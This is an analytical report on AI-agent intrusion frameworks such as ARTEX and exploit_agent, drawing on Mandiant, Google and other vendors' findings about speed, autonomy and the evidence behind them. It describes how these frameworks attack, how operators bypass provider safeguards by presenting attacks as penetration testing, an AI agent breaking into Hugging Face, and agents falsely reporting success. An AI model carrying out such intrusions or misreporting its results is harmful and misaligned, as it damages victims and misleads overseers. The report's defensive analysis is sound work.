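# Machine-speed intrusions: what Mandiant and Google reported about ARTEX and similar AI attack frameworks

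## Background: how intrusions work and what ARTEX is

ARTEX is an open-source program in which AI agents carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in an organisation's systems before a real attacker finds them. A developer using the pseudonym "Autumn-27" published it in July 2026. Within weeks, attackers were running it against organisations that had not authorised any testing. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) and Mandiant, Google's incident response business, warned about the resulting intrusions on 30 October 2026 in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to defence and repair.

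In this report, an intrusion means unauthorised entry into an organisation's systems and what the intruder does there. ARTEX is one of several agentic offensive frameworks, which are software in which language-model agents plan and carry out the steps of a penetration test or an attack, using ordinary security tools.

Mandiant and GTIG describe these intrusions as running at "machine speed", meaning that software sets the pace rather than a person thinking and typing. The phrase is ambiguous, because it can refer to how long one intrusion takes, how many actions are performed per hour, or how many targets are attacked at once. For example, a framework that attacks two hundred companies in parallel may well take as long on each one as a person would.

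### The stages of an intrusion

A hypothetical freight company with a few hundred employees has a public website, a portal where suppliers upload invoices, and an internal file server that holds customer records. One Monday, an intruder tries to steal those records.

The first stage is reconnaissance. At 09:00 the intruder's software starts requesting pages from every internet address the company owns, to learn which systems respond and what they run. The web server's log already shows the burst of requests, but nobody is checking it.

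At 10:00, the intruder gains initial access through a flaw in the supplier portal that the company never patched, and uses it to run commands on the portal's server. The intruder belongs to a group that only breaks in. At 10:30, the group passes its access to a second group, whose business is stealing data.

The account that the thieves now control can do very little, so they need privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights. At 11:15 they find an administrator's password in a forgotten settings file. This gives them privileged access, which means control of an account or system with administrator rights. At 12:00 they use the password to log in to the file server. Moving from one machine to another in this way is called lateral movement. The last stage is theft or damage. By 15:00 they have copied out the customer records. Another group might have encrypted the files and demanded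 a ransom.

Meanwhile, the company responded slowly. The web server's log took 20 minutes to reach the central monitoring system, which raised an alert at 09:20. The alert sat in a queue until 16:00, when an analyst began investigating it. At 17:00 the analyst concluded that someone had broken in. Getting permission to take the portal and the file server out of service took 40 minutes, and doing it took another 20. The analyst used EDR (endpoint detection and response), software that monitors individual machines for malicious activity and can isolate them. The company achieved containment at 18:00, meaning that the intruder could go no further.

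In real intrusions, intruders repeat stages, and one who starts with a stolen administrator password can skip escalation. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a warning dated 13 November, groups the observed activity under much the same headings. It adds establishing a foothold, so that the intruder can come back, and a second round of reconnaissance inside the network.

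### Five measures of time

Security companies time intrusions in several ways, and the figures are easy to confuse. Monday's events at the freight company illustrate all five measures below.

| Measure | Starts | Ends | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-off time | One group gains access (10:00) | A second group takes it over (10:30) | 30 minutes |
| Breakout time | Entry on the first machine (10:00) | Movement to a second machine (12:00) | 2 hours |
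| Detection window | First observable sign (09:00) | The intruder reaches the objective (15:00) | 6 hours |
| Dwell time | First entry (10:00) | Discovery of the intrusion (17:00) | 7 hours |
| Response time | First observable sign (09:00) | Effective containment (18:00) | 9 hours |

The company lost its data because its response time was longer than the detection window. Dwell time does little to explain the loss. If the analyst had found the break-in two weeks later, the dwell time would have been 14 days, but the detection window would still have been six hours. A more skilled analyst would not have helped much either, because most of the delay came from the queue. Triage, decision and action took two hours in total, and even if they had taken no time, containment would have come at 16:00, an hour after the records were gone.

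Dwell time and hand-off time also diverge in real cases. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the short edition of its yearly survey of investigations, found that the median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025, while the median hand-off time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Dwell time rose because of spies and North Korean IT workers who operate from inside the companies that employ them. Both want to stay unnoticed for as long as possible, and the median for each was 122 days. Hand-off time fell because the groups that break in now often install their partners' tools during the first infection, instead of selling the access on underground markets later.

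Neither change required AI agents. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and it attributed the great majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. A very short time in an intrusion report is therefore not by itself a sign that an AI agent was involved.

### How Mandiant and GTIG know what they report

Organisations hire Mandiant's consultants when they suspect or have discovered a break-in. The consultants reconstruct a timeline like the one above from what the intruder left behind, such as logs, malicious files and login records. GTIG follows attackers across many cases and groups intrusions that seem to come from the same people.

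Mandiant's consultants spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025. According to the full edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) opened files on 83 campaigns that year, and Mandiant had investigated incidents in 35 of them. A campaign is a set of intrusions with a single objective at several targets. GTIG relied on other sources for the remaining campaigns. Its reports on AI misuse also draw on Google's own products. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on Mandiant's engagements, GTIG's research and Gemini, Google's language model. The news site CyberInsider lists similar sources for the third-quarter edition, including activity that Google's platform defences had detected.

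Mandiant's data is good evidence about particular intrusions but weaker evidence about how common they are, because it comes from organisations that learned of an intrusion and then called for help. In 2025 Mandiant found that 52% of its clients had detected the intrusion themselves, 34% had learned of it from an outside party, and 14% had learned of it from the attackers. Organisations would rarely call about an intrusion that EDR stopped in the first minute, and they wouldn't call about one that nobody discovered.

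Gemini also gives Google only a limited view of ARTEX, because Google can't see what passes through competitors' models. The FBI lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models that work with ARTEX, with DeepSeek's cheaper "Flash" models the most common on attackers' servers.

### What an agent adds to a scanner

Penetration testers have used automation for decades. A vulnerability scanner runs a fixed set of checks on each system and lists possible flaws, which a person must follow up. Attack toolkits such as Metasploit can exploit a flaw, but a person still picks the module and the target. AppSec Santa, a site about security tools, calls these older toolkits "playbook executors", which is roughly accurate because they follow predefined steps and can't reason about anything new.

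An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, running a tool, reading the output and deciding what to try next. On the freight company's network, a scanner might only report that the supplier portal was out of date. An agent could test whether the flaw was usable, look around the server, recognise a password in a settings file and try it elsewhere. Each of those steps was possible before, but now a person doesn't have to connect them.

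The clearest comparison with people comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2026), a controlled test of ten professionals, six existing AI agents and the researchers' own agent system, ARTEMIS, on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS is a research system unrelated to ARTEX. According to Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, when a scan found something of interest, ARTEMIS started sub-agents to investigate it in parallel, up to eight at a time and nearly three on average. The human testers followed one lead after another. ARTEMIS was also the only participant still submitting new vulnerabilities after eight and a half hours.

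This technology is new. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, December 2025) still described fully automated penetration testing as a significant research challenge. Autumn-27 released ARTEX seven months later.

### The parts of ARTEX

*ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Talos, the threat research arm of the network company Cisco, has the plainest description of the design. The operator, who runs the framework, gives it a target and an objective in ordinary language. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools, many of which are free and familiar to any tester. The framework records the systems it has found, their weaknesses and its progress in a shared graph, which links each item to related ones.

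Suppose the operator wants the freight company's customer records. The planner might begin with a single task, to find the company's internet-facing systems. A worker runs a scan and finds the website and the supplier portal, which are added to the graph. The planner can now send one worker to each. If the worker on the website fails, the attack can continue because the other is already inside the portal. When that worker finds the administrator's password, it is added to the graph too, so any worker that later finds the file server can try it without a person having to remember it.

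ARTEX has no language model of its own and instead queries an external one chosen by the operator. If a provider notices misuse and closes the account, the operator can switch to another provider. The FBI says DeepSeek's Flash models are popular because they are cheap, capable enough, and have no visible safeguards when the operator presents the work as penetration testing.

ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, called the controller, and directs its agents from there. As The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) points out, this means there is no ARTEX program to find on a victim's machine. The victim sees web requests, logins and commands. ARTEX doesn't include software for keeping control of machines after a break-in, but operators can connect such software through a standard interface, and Cisco Talos has found several controllers where they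 had installed it.

Other frameworks have a similar general design. Cairn, another Chinese-developed tool, was a design reference for ARTEX. PentAGI is open source and has a web page where the operator can watch the agents work. It can also keep a graph of targets, tools and weaknesses if users turn this on, according to Help Net Security's *PentAGI*. CyberStrikeAI has appeared in real attacks alongside ARTEX, according to research by the security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky reported in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026).

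### From release to withdrawal

ARTEX's author, Autumn-27, put it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026, under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code. The date comes from the internet-scanning company Censys, as reported in *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), a detailed history of the project by the small outlet YAC News. Autumn-27 had already published a popular tool for scanning an organisation's internet-facing systems.

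The FBI says malicious use of ARTEX had begun by August. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published by the security company CrowdStrike on 7 October, disclosed one campaign in which attackers stole data from financial institutions. In a statement dated the next day, Autumn-27 denied involvement in the attacks and said that ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing. Autumn-27 also said that the project would receive no more updates and become closed source. The code disappeared from public view at about the same time. It is unclear whether Autumn-27 deleted it or made it private, because GitHub shows visitors the same page in both cases.

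The withdrawal did little to limit ARTEX's spread, because anyone who had downloaded the code still had it and the licence allowed them to pass it on. The Hacker News reports that an English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. Most of the exposed ARTEX servers that researchers had counted by late November first appeared after that day. Developers have also produced forks, which are copies that someone else changes and maintains. The security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families of forks, some under new names. There is also a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, which the FBI and Google both mention without naming the seller.

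According to YAC News, someone hid a backdoor in one of these copies, a ready-made package downloaded about 9,000 times. The backdoor gave outsiders control of the computers running the package, including those of at least some would-be intruders.

### How much a person does

"AI-driven" covers very different arrangements, and they have different consequences for speed.

At one end, a person directs each step. The attacker asks a language model for a script or advice, reads the answer, acts on it and decides what to do next. A framework that waits for approval before every action works much the same way. The model may save hours of work, but the intrusion still stops whenever the attacker is away.

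In the middle, a person sets the objective, and the agents choose and carry out the individual steps. The operator occasionally checks in to change priorities or drop a target. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes such a case from CrowdStrike's research, in which an operator from a group with links to China used ARTEX to direct parallel attacks on more than 200 organisations within 11 days. The agents shared what they learned and changed course when blocked. "Machine speed" here refers mainly to the number of targets attacked at once.

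At the most automated end, no person takes part once the system is running, though it is harder to say how often this happens. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), which is based on a view into attackers' own consoles, describes operators setting an objective and leaving the agents to pursue it, "often with very little human involvement". The FBI describes "minimal human interaction" after the first instruction. Both descriptions allow for some human involvement. Cisco Talos says it has seen these frameworks automate the full attack chain, but on the same page it treats autonomous lateral movement and data theft as the likely next development, so "full" probably doesn't include the final stages of the freight company intrusion.

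Investigators can seldom tell from a victim's logs whether an operator steered the agents or left them unattended, because the logs contain the agents' actions but not the operator's instructions. To find out, they generally need records from the controller or from the company that supplies the model.

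## What Mandiant and Google reported from their investigations

Google published three reports on attackers' use of AI agents in the autumn of 2026. GTIG's quarterly report of 8 September described the theft of thousands of credentials in under six hours. The second report, on 30 October, warned about ARTEX. On 16 November, GTIG reported a system that turned newly published security patches into attacks without anyone directing it.

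### The warning of 30 October

*ARTEX and Friends*, the guide to defence and repair, has eight authors from Mandiant and Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG). Its summary describes "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use ARTEX and similar frameworks. The guide opens with recent "highly-automated" intrusions and refers back to the September report, from 52 days earlier, in which GTIG had noted that the more forward-looking attackers were beginning to move from simple prompts to agents.

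Several ARTEX intrusions had become public in between. Vehent (2026) collected them in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, a week before the warning. Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October, and CrowdStrike traced the tooling to ARTEX. On 21 October, Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX to compromise a ConnectWise application that many customers share. This was a supply chain compromise, in which attackers break into a supplier's product to reach the customers who depend on it.

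According to Vehent, the attackers in these campaigns used mid-range models that anyone can download. They automated old techniques and applied them to many targets, without using any zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about).

ARTEX is the only framework named in the title of the October warning. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) points out that GTIG's November report also covers Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI.

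The summary and opening contain two claims about behaviour, both fairly loose. "Highly automated" is weaker than "autonomous". It fits the middle of the scale of human involvement and allows for an operator who occasionally steps in.

"Machine speed" is harder to define, partly because Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had already used the phrase with another meaning. In its May report, GTIG wrote that language models could now make tactical decisions "at machine speed", which refers to how quickly an agent picks its next step. In October the phrase described whole intrusions, which can be slow even when the agent decides quickly. An agent that chooses a scan in three seconds still has to wait if the scan takes 40 minutes.

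The summary and opening sentences give no figure for "machine speed" either. Measuring it would require the number of intrusions, the spread of their durations, and a comparison group of intrusions run by people against similar targets. Suppose Mandiant had investigated five ARTEX intrusions that lasted 3, 5, 8, 40 and 200 hours. "Machine speed" might be a fair description of the two shortest, but the median would be eight hours. The phrase could equally describe a small advantage in elapsed time, if human intruders on similar networks had a median of ten hours, or a very large one, if their median were four days.

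So the October warning is good evidence that experienced investigators believe the pace has changed. The best source for an actual duration is the case GTIG published in September.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

GTIG's September report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covers activity from the second quarter of 2026. Its best-known case is a theft of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, which prove to a computer system that a user is allowed in. Mandiant traced the theft to an attacker who was probably after money.

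SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) gives the clearest account of the order of events. The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, the rented computers that run its services. The attacker then built a multi-agent framework using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. The framework scanned other organisations' systems for weaknesses and collected credentials from the ones it could get into. The attacker obtained thousands of credentials, all belonging to third parties rather than to the organisation whose cloud infrastructure ran the framework.

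The operator therefore supplied quite a lot:

- a foothold in somebody else's cloud
- the objective
- the chatbot and a prompt, which ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* calls a simple one
- text files, prepared in advance, that served as playbooks for the agents

The agents managed the scanning, fixed errors as they came up, and switched the internet addresses the traffic came from, all without manual intervention. Because the addresses belonged to a legitimate organisation, the traffic looked legitimate to the systems that received it.

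This case falls in the middle of the scale. A person broke in, decided what to steal and started the agents, which then carried out the individual steps. The case is clearer than most because Mandiant could see what the attacker had assembled as well as what reached the victims.

#### What the six hours measure

Many headlines used the six-hour figure, but accounts differ on when the six hours began. ITPro's opening sentence includes the break-in at the cloud customer and attributes it to AI agents, but the article later counts only planning, building and carrying out the campaign. The later version fits better with SiliconANGLE's order of events, in which the attacker built the framework after getting in. In that case, the six hours exclude the original break-in, which could have taken minutes or weeks.

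The six-hour figure roughly measures how long one attacker took to go from an idea to a finished campaign against many targets. That makes it hard to compare with the usual measures, breakout time and dwell time. An individual victim may have lost its credentials within a few minutes at some point during those six hours.

"Thousands" of credentials in six hours means at least 2,000, or an average of one every 11 seconds. The actual pace must have been higher, since part of the six hours went on planning and building. This rate can't be used to estimate the number of victims, because a single badly protected server can hold hundreds of credentials.

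One credential every 11 seconds is far faster than a person could work by hand, but an ordinary script could manage it, and criminals were scanning the internet with scripts long before language models existed. The agents probably saved the most time by writing the software and repairing it when it broke, which used to take a programmer days. According to CyberInsider, GTIG's researchers also considered the techniques unremarkable, and thought the case mattered because of how quickly and independently the agents had combined them.

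John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, made a more general prediction in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), saying that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". This is a reasonable forecast about incentives. Whether six hours is already too fast depends on the defender. At the freight company, an alert waited in a queue for six hours and 40 minutes, so the whole campaign could have been over before the analyst opened it.

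### How far automation had gone by September

Google Threat Intelligence Group's findings changed quickly. In May, it reported that attackers mostly used language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. These attackers belong at the end of the scale where a person directs each step.

The May report also described an early example of a more automated attack. An attacker with suspected links to China had used two agentic tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike kept a lasting record of what it had found about the target and switched between scanning tools based on its own reasoning. Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real. GTIG thought the combination pointed towards frameworks that need very little human oversight. This case also falls in the middle of the scale,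 but only for the first stages of an intrusion, because GTIG didn't describe the agents moving through a network or taking data out of it.

By September, GTIG had also found a server, left exposed by its operator, that was running an agentic reconnaissance platform called "Recon". CyberInsider reports that Recon later became a working dashboard that could sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. The speed of checking matters because the owners might replace the secrets before a thief finds out which ones still work.

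An espionage group with alleged links to China used Gemini to design a penetration testing framework that would carry out the early steps of an intrusion by itself. According to SiliconANGLE, the group tried to build the framework but did not succeed, and Google disabled the assets connected with the work.

Google could see that attempt because the group was using Google's model. SiliconANGLE reports that GTIG suspects UNC6508, another group with alleged links to China, of running open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside cloud environments it has broken into. Model providers can't monitor prompts sent to a model that an attacker hosts, so the attempts Google catches in Gemini may come disproportionately from less careful groups.

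GTIG was cautious in September about how far this had gone, and two outlets reported its statement differently. SiliconANGLE reported that GTIG had not observed any fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. CyberInsider reported more narrowly that GTIG had not observed attackers using pipelines that both discover and exploit zero-days, end to end, against real targets. The November report made the broader statement out of date ten weeks later.

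### exploit_agent

When a company fixes a security flaw in its software, it publishes a changed version called a patch. The patch protects everyone who installs it, but attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new and working out why those lines changed. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then at greater risk than before. Turning a patch into an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, traditionally took a skilled person hours or days, and often longer.

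GTIG's November report describes a system that does this work continuously, which the researchers called "exploit_agent". The fullest press account is Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. The system links several AI agents, which use both leading commercial-grade models and locally hosted ones. It monitors widely used software and compares the code before and after each patch to identify the flaw it fixes. It then writes an exploit for that flaw and runs it automatically.

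Attackers had already used a language model for parts of this work. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. That gave the group a larger stock of exploits, but somebody still had to take one and use it, which exploit_agent makes unnecessary.

#### The evidence and the targets

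The evidence Otto describes comes from the attackers' own material. GTIG and Mandiant found the system's code, along with scripts for exploring a network from the inside, guessing passwords and installing web shells. A web shell is a small program on a web server that lets an intruder send it commands from outside. One of the scripts deleted rival attackers' web shells, so whoever wrote it expected to find other intruders already there.

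A staging server, a machine where attackers keep their tools and what they have collected, also held data about victims. The data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. This evidence separates exploit_agent from a laboratory project or the stalled attempt that GTIG had reported in September, because code alone only shows what someone meant to build.

#### How much ran without people

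In the passage that Otto quotes, Google wrote that attackers had for the first time used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" with no human in the loop. This covers the steps from a patch to a working break-in, and for those steps exploit_agent is at the most automated end of the scale. The vendors had already found and fixed the flaws that the tools "discovered", so CyberInsider's narrower version of the September statement, about zero-days, still holds.

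Otto goes further, writing that Google's analysts believe AI ran the whole attack with no human involved at any stage. The scripts for guessing passwords and exploring networks would fit that account, because they belong to the stages after the break-in, but an operator could also run such scripts by hand. The quoted sentence is therefore weaker evidence for AI's role in the later stages than for its role in the exploit.

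"No human in the loop" describes the system only once it is running. Someone still had to build it, pay for the language models or steal access to them, and switch it on. One of its configuration files shows where to enter API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid service such as a language model.

Google's "first" also needs a qualification. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Otto mentions the incident and says the agent didn't appear to be aiming at specific targets. An AI system had therefore already carried out a serious break-in. The November case was new because criminals or spies had built the system for that purpose.

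#### Why Google thinks the operators speak Russian

The attribution is based on Russian-language comments in the code, including one in the configuration file with instructions for the user to put the keys for "auto-exploitation" there and not in a chat.

That is reasonable evidence about language but weak evidence about anything else, because people speak Russian in many countries, criminals reuse each other's code, and anyone can plant misleading comments. Google did not name a group or a state, which seems right. The comment about the chat is a slightly stronger clue than the rest. It reads like something a coding chatbot would write to the person it was helping, and chatbots generally answer in the language they are addressed in. If a chatbot did write the comment, the person asking for the code probably wrote in Russian, even if a model produced every line.

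#### Speed in exchange for stealth

According to Otto, GTIG found that these tools sacrifice stealth for speed. They succeed without help but leave conspicuous traces. A careful human intruder might watch a network for a week, then log in once with the right password during office hours. An automated system with hundreds of other targets gains little from waiting that long. It can keep trying after each failure, and many of those failures are logged.

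Noise improves defenders' chance of detecting an intrusion in time only if a person or program acts quickly on the alerts. At the freight company, a noisy intruder would have set off more alerts on Monday morning, but they would have joined the same queue, and the records would still have been gone by 15:00.

The finding may also be biased, because investigators are more likely to find noisy tools than quiet ones. If another group had built a slower, more careful version of exploit_agent, GTIG would have been less likely to find it. The trade-off probably holds for the tools GTIG has seen, but it may not be a permanent feature of AI-run attacks.

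#### What it changes for defenders

The most important consequence is for patching. An organisation that takes two weeks to install a patch has always been taking a risk, but in the past most flaws did not attract a skilled attacker that quickly. If software can read every patch on the day it comes out, the organisation has to assume that somebody will try to exploit each serious flaw. Otto's article does not say how soon after a patch exploit_agent first attacks, so it is unclear how long an organisation can safely wait.

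GTIG considers it highly likely that attackers will keep using such frameworks against organisations around the world, because the frameworks take little skill to use, can easily be extended with new exploits and can scale to a very large number of targets.

### Sightings of Cairn and PentAGI

The November report also covers open-source frameworks. Google observed tools including Cairn and PentAGI in activity aimed at an aerospace organisation in the United States and at organisations across Asia. Otto describes the activity as "targeting" these organisations, which doesn't necessarily mean that any of them were breached.

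These sightings show that the problem is wider than ARTEX. Autumn-27's decision to withdraw ARTEX could not have affected attackers who were using something else. The sightings provide little information about speed, however, and it is hard to place them on the scale of human involvement, because an attacker using PentAGI might watch its web page all day and change the plan every ten minutes, or might leave it running unattended.

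Google also reported that a group linked to China was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage. The project resembles the effort that stalled before September, although a different group may be behind it. Because the framework was still being built, the report is for now evidence of the group's intentions rather than of any intrusion.

### More zero-days and many broken exploits

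The only figures in the 16 November report that cover more than individual cases are Google's monthly counts of exploited zero-days. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for a jump of that size. If zero-days came to light independently at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 37 years. Such months are likely to be more common than that because zero-days tend to cluster. One group may use several in the same campaign, and investigators who find one start looking for others. A single month also doesn't establish a trend, but the number had already risen from eight to 11 before August.

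It is much less clear that AI agents caused the increase. The count includes every exploited zero-day, however the attacker found it. It would exclude the two best-known examples of agent-run attacks, because exploit_agent uses flaws that already have patches and Vehent found no zero-days in the ARTEX campaigns. Better detection could also raise the count, since defenders use AI to search for vulnerabilities too.

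There is direct evidence of at least one AI-built zero-day exploit. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using an exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool. GTIG worked with the vendor and may have stopped the attack before it began. GTIG had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, mainly because the code was full of tutorial-style explanations, was laid out like a textbook example and included a made-up severity score.

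That kind of evidence is available only when attackers are careless enough to leave it in. Nobody can reliably tell whether a model or a person found each of the 22 zero-days from August.

The November report also includes evidence that more AI doesn't necessarily mean more successful attacks. On 21 October, patches came out for two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used on many web servers. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them didn't work, and Google thinks AI probably generated them.

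It has apparently become very easy to produce something that looks like an exploit. Someone who publishes a chatbot's exploit without testing it increases the number of published exploits but not the danger. By contrast, exploit_agent runs the exploits it writes. If one fails, nothing happens at the target, and the system can try another.

The failures are only partly reassuring for defenders. If 300 exploits appeared and 95% were useless, 15 would still work, and attackers need only one. Defenders would have to find out which 15 those are. Even a useless exploit takes up their time when they test it and when an attacker tries it against their servers and sets off an alert.

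### What cases like these can establish

Investigators who have access to the right machines can establish that something happened, and often in what order. One working exploit_agent is enough to show that criminals can automate the path from a patch to a break-in. In the credential theft, the cloud break-in came first and the framework second, and knowing that order makes it possible to say what the six hours probably measure.

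Investigations are still weak evidence of how common any of this is. GTIG might have reported a single case whether ten groups or a thousand were running something like exploit_agent in November. Even with a thousand, it might have come across only one, or found several and chosen the most interesting for its report.

The change between September and November has the same weakness. GTIG had seen no fully autonomous pipeline in September, and by November it had seen one. Attackers may have made a great deal of progress in those ten weeks, or they may have been running such systems since the spring and GTIG happened to find the right server in the autumn. Probably both the attacks and what Google could see of them changed, but the reports don't give enough information to separate the two.

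The choice of cases also affects how fast these intrusions appear to be. A credential theft in under six hours makes a more striking example than a failed three-week intrusion, which investigators might not even recognise as the work of an agent. Six hours is therefore safer to treat as near the fast end than as typical. Finding a typical duration would require something like the median that Mandiant calculates for dwell time, but for intrusions run by agents alone.

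The press articles about this system draw on the same Google research, so they don't add independent evidence. They include Otto's article, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), *Google Spots AI Agent Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Waqas, 2026), and *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026). Press coverage also tends to broaden the claim. Markovic's headline is close to Google's own sentence, but Information Age's headline, *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), could refer to multiple entire intrusions.

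Google also has a commercial interest in how people read these reports. It sells security software, Mandiant's services and access to its threat intelligence. A box at the top of the October warning invites readers to contact Mandiant's consultants, and one in the November report offers a product demonstration. On the same day as the November report, Google published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a short companion post whose summary promotes Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini.

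Mandiant and Google sell security, but that doesn't make their findings false, and professional investigators are often the only people with access to the evidence. The commercial interest is easier to see in the wording than in the facts. "New paradigm", "significant threshold" and "era" sound promotional, but some of the facts don't help a company sell protection against autonomous attacks. In September GTIG said it had not yet seen the most newsworthy kind of attack, and in November it said most of the PHP exploits didn't work.

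## Records from the attackers' side: exposed servers and model-provider logs

Mandiant and GTIG mostly have to infer what an intruder did from traces on the victim's systems. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, investigators could read the attackers' own records instead. Most came from servers that the attackers had failed to secure, and one set came from the company whose language model the attackers were using. CrowdStrike's account of 29 October 2026 is the most detailed, and covers a single ARTEX controller that attackers used against more than 200 organisations.

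### What a transcript adds to a victim's logs

Agentic frameworks keep transcripts of the operator's instructions, the agents' commands and the results, usually with times. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the framework has to store the history of the attack and send the relevant parts to the model again at each step. Everyday AI tools such as Claude Code and Cursor also leave prompt logs on the computers where people run them. Cisco Talos has collected many of these logs and uses them to study attackers.

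At the freight company, 45 minutes passed between the thieves finding the administrator's password and logging in to the file server. The company's logs might contain nothing from that time. The agent could have been waiting for a slow scan, working on other companies, or stopped until the operator came back. A transcript of the agent's session would explain the gap. If the operator told the agent at 11:58 to try the file server, a person made the decision and the agent took two minutes to carry it out. If the transcript contained no instruction but forty failed logins on machines that the company didn't monitor, the agent was working alone and making poor guesses.

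An operator can also be closely involved in an intrusion without directly accessing the victim's network. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an exposed server that the security company CloudSEK traced to the espionage group Silent Lynx. The operator had connected an AI agent to the messaging service Telegram and could therefore direct an intrusion from a phone. The victims' logs would contain the agent's commands but not the operator's Telegram messages.

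Victims also see only their own part of a campaign. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that Wiz, Google's cloud security company, tied to activity at more than a dozen organisations. At one target, the requests came from more than 220 internet addresses. Wiz could link the attacks partly because the agents labelled their work with a task number that kept rising from one victim to the next. A single victim would have had only a few of these numbers and couldn't have known what the others were for.

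Attackers usually expose their records through carelessness. ARTEX's web console was open to the internet by default, and according to McCarthy and Ramati, many operators never restricted access to it. *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an attacker who ran AI agents on someone else's server. The owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's whole working directory and gave it to researchers. In October, the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to ransomware criminals. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the servers held 8,257 AI messages.

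The available transcripts come disproportionately from careless attackers, and a more careful group might supervise its agents more closely. Transcripts are also better evidence of what an agent tried than of what it achieved. Language models sometimes report success when they have failed, so checking their claims requires evidence from the victim.

### The VAPOR PANDA campaign

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes the attacks to VAPOR PANDA, a group that the company links to China. The group has been active since 2021, mainly against governments, think tanks, and energy and mining organisations. CrowdStrike had not seen it use AI-driven tools before.

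The activity began on 17 October 2026, and over the next 11 days the group used one ARTEX controller against organisations in at least 14 countries. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the controller intermittently exposed the attackers' tools, target files and agent transcripts, and that CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from it.

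*China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the 11 days end just before CrowdStrike published its findings and that the campaign was still active on 30 October. The 11 days are therefore the period CrowdStrike reported on, and they show little about how long the group needed for any one target.

The figure "more than 200 organisations" refers to targets. CrowdStrike's figures for what happened to them vary considerably with the standard of proof.

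| Status | Organisations | Where CrowdStrike gave the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted | More than 200 | Its own post |
| Intrusion confirmed, or likely with moderate confidence | About 70% of targets, or roughly 140 | Comments to CyberScoop |
| Activity after entry confirmed | 9 | Its own post |
| Others where attackers guessed passwords or scanned for credentials | At least 12 | Its own post |

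At the nine organisations, the attackers installed a backdoor called BLOODALCHEMY, tried passwords on other accounts and explored the networks. The campaign's victims included an interior ministry in the Middle East and the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, where CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions. A third Latin American foreign ministry was probably also a victim.

The figures of nine and 140 can both be right, because an attacker who plants a web shell and moves on to the next target has broken in but may do nothing further that an investigator can confirm. The headline of Kapko's article states that the group compromised 140 targets, but omits that CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence in some of them. Nine, less than 5% of the targets, is the safer number for intrusions that went beyond the initial break-in.

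### What the agents and the operator did

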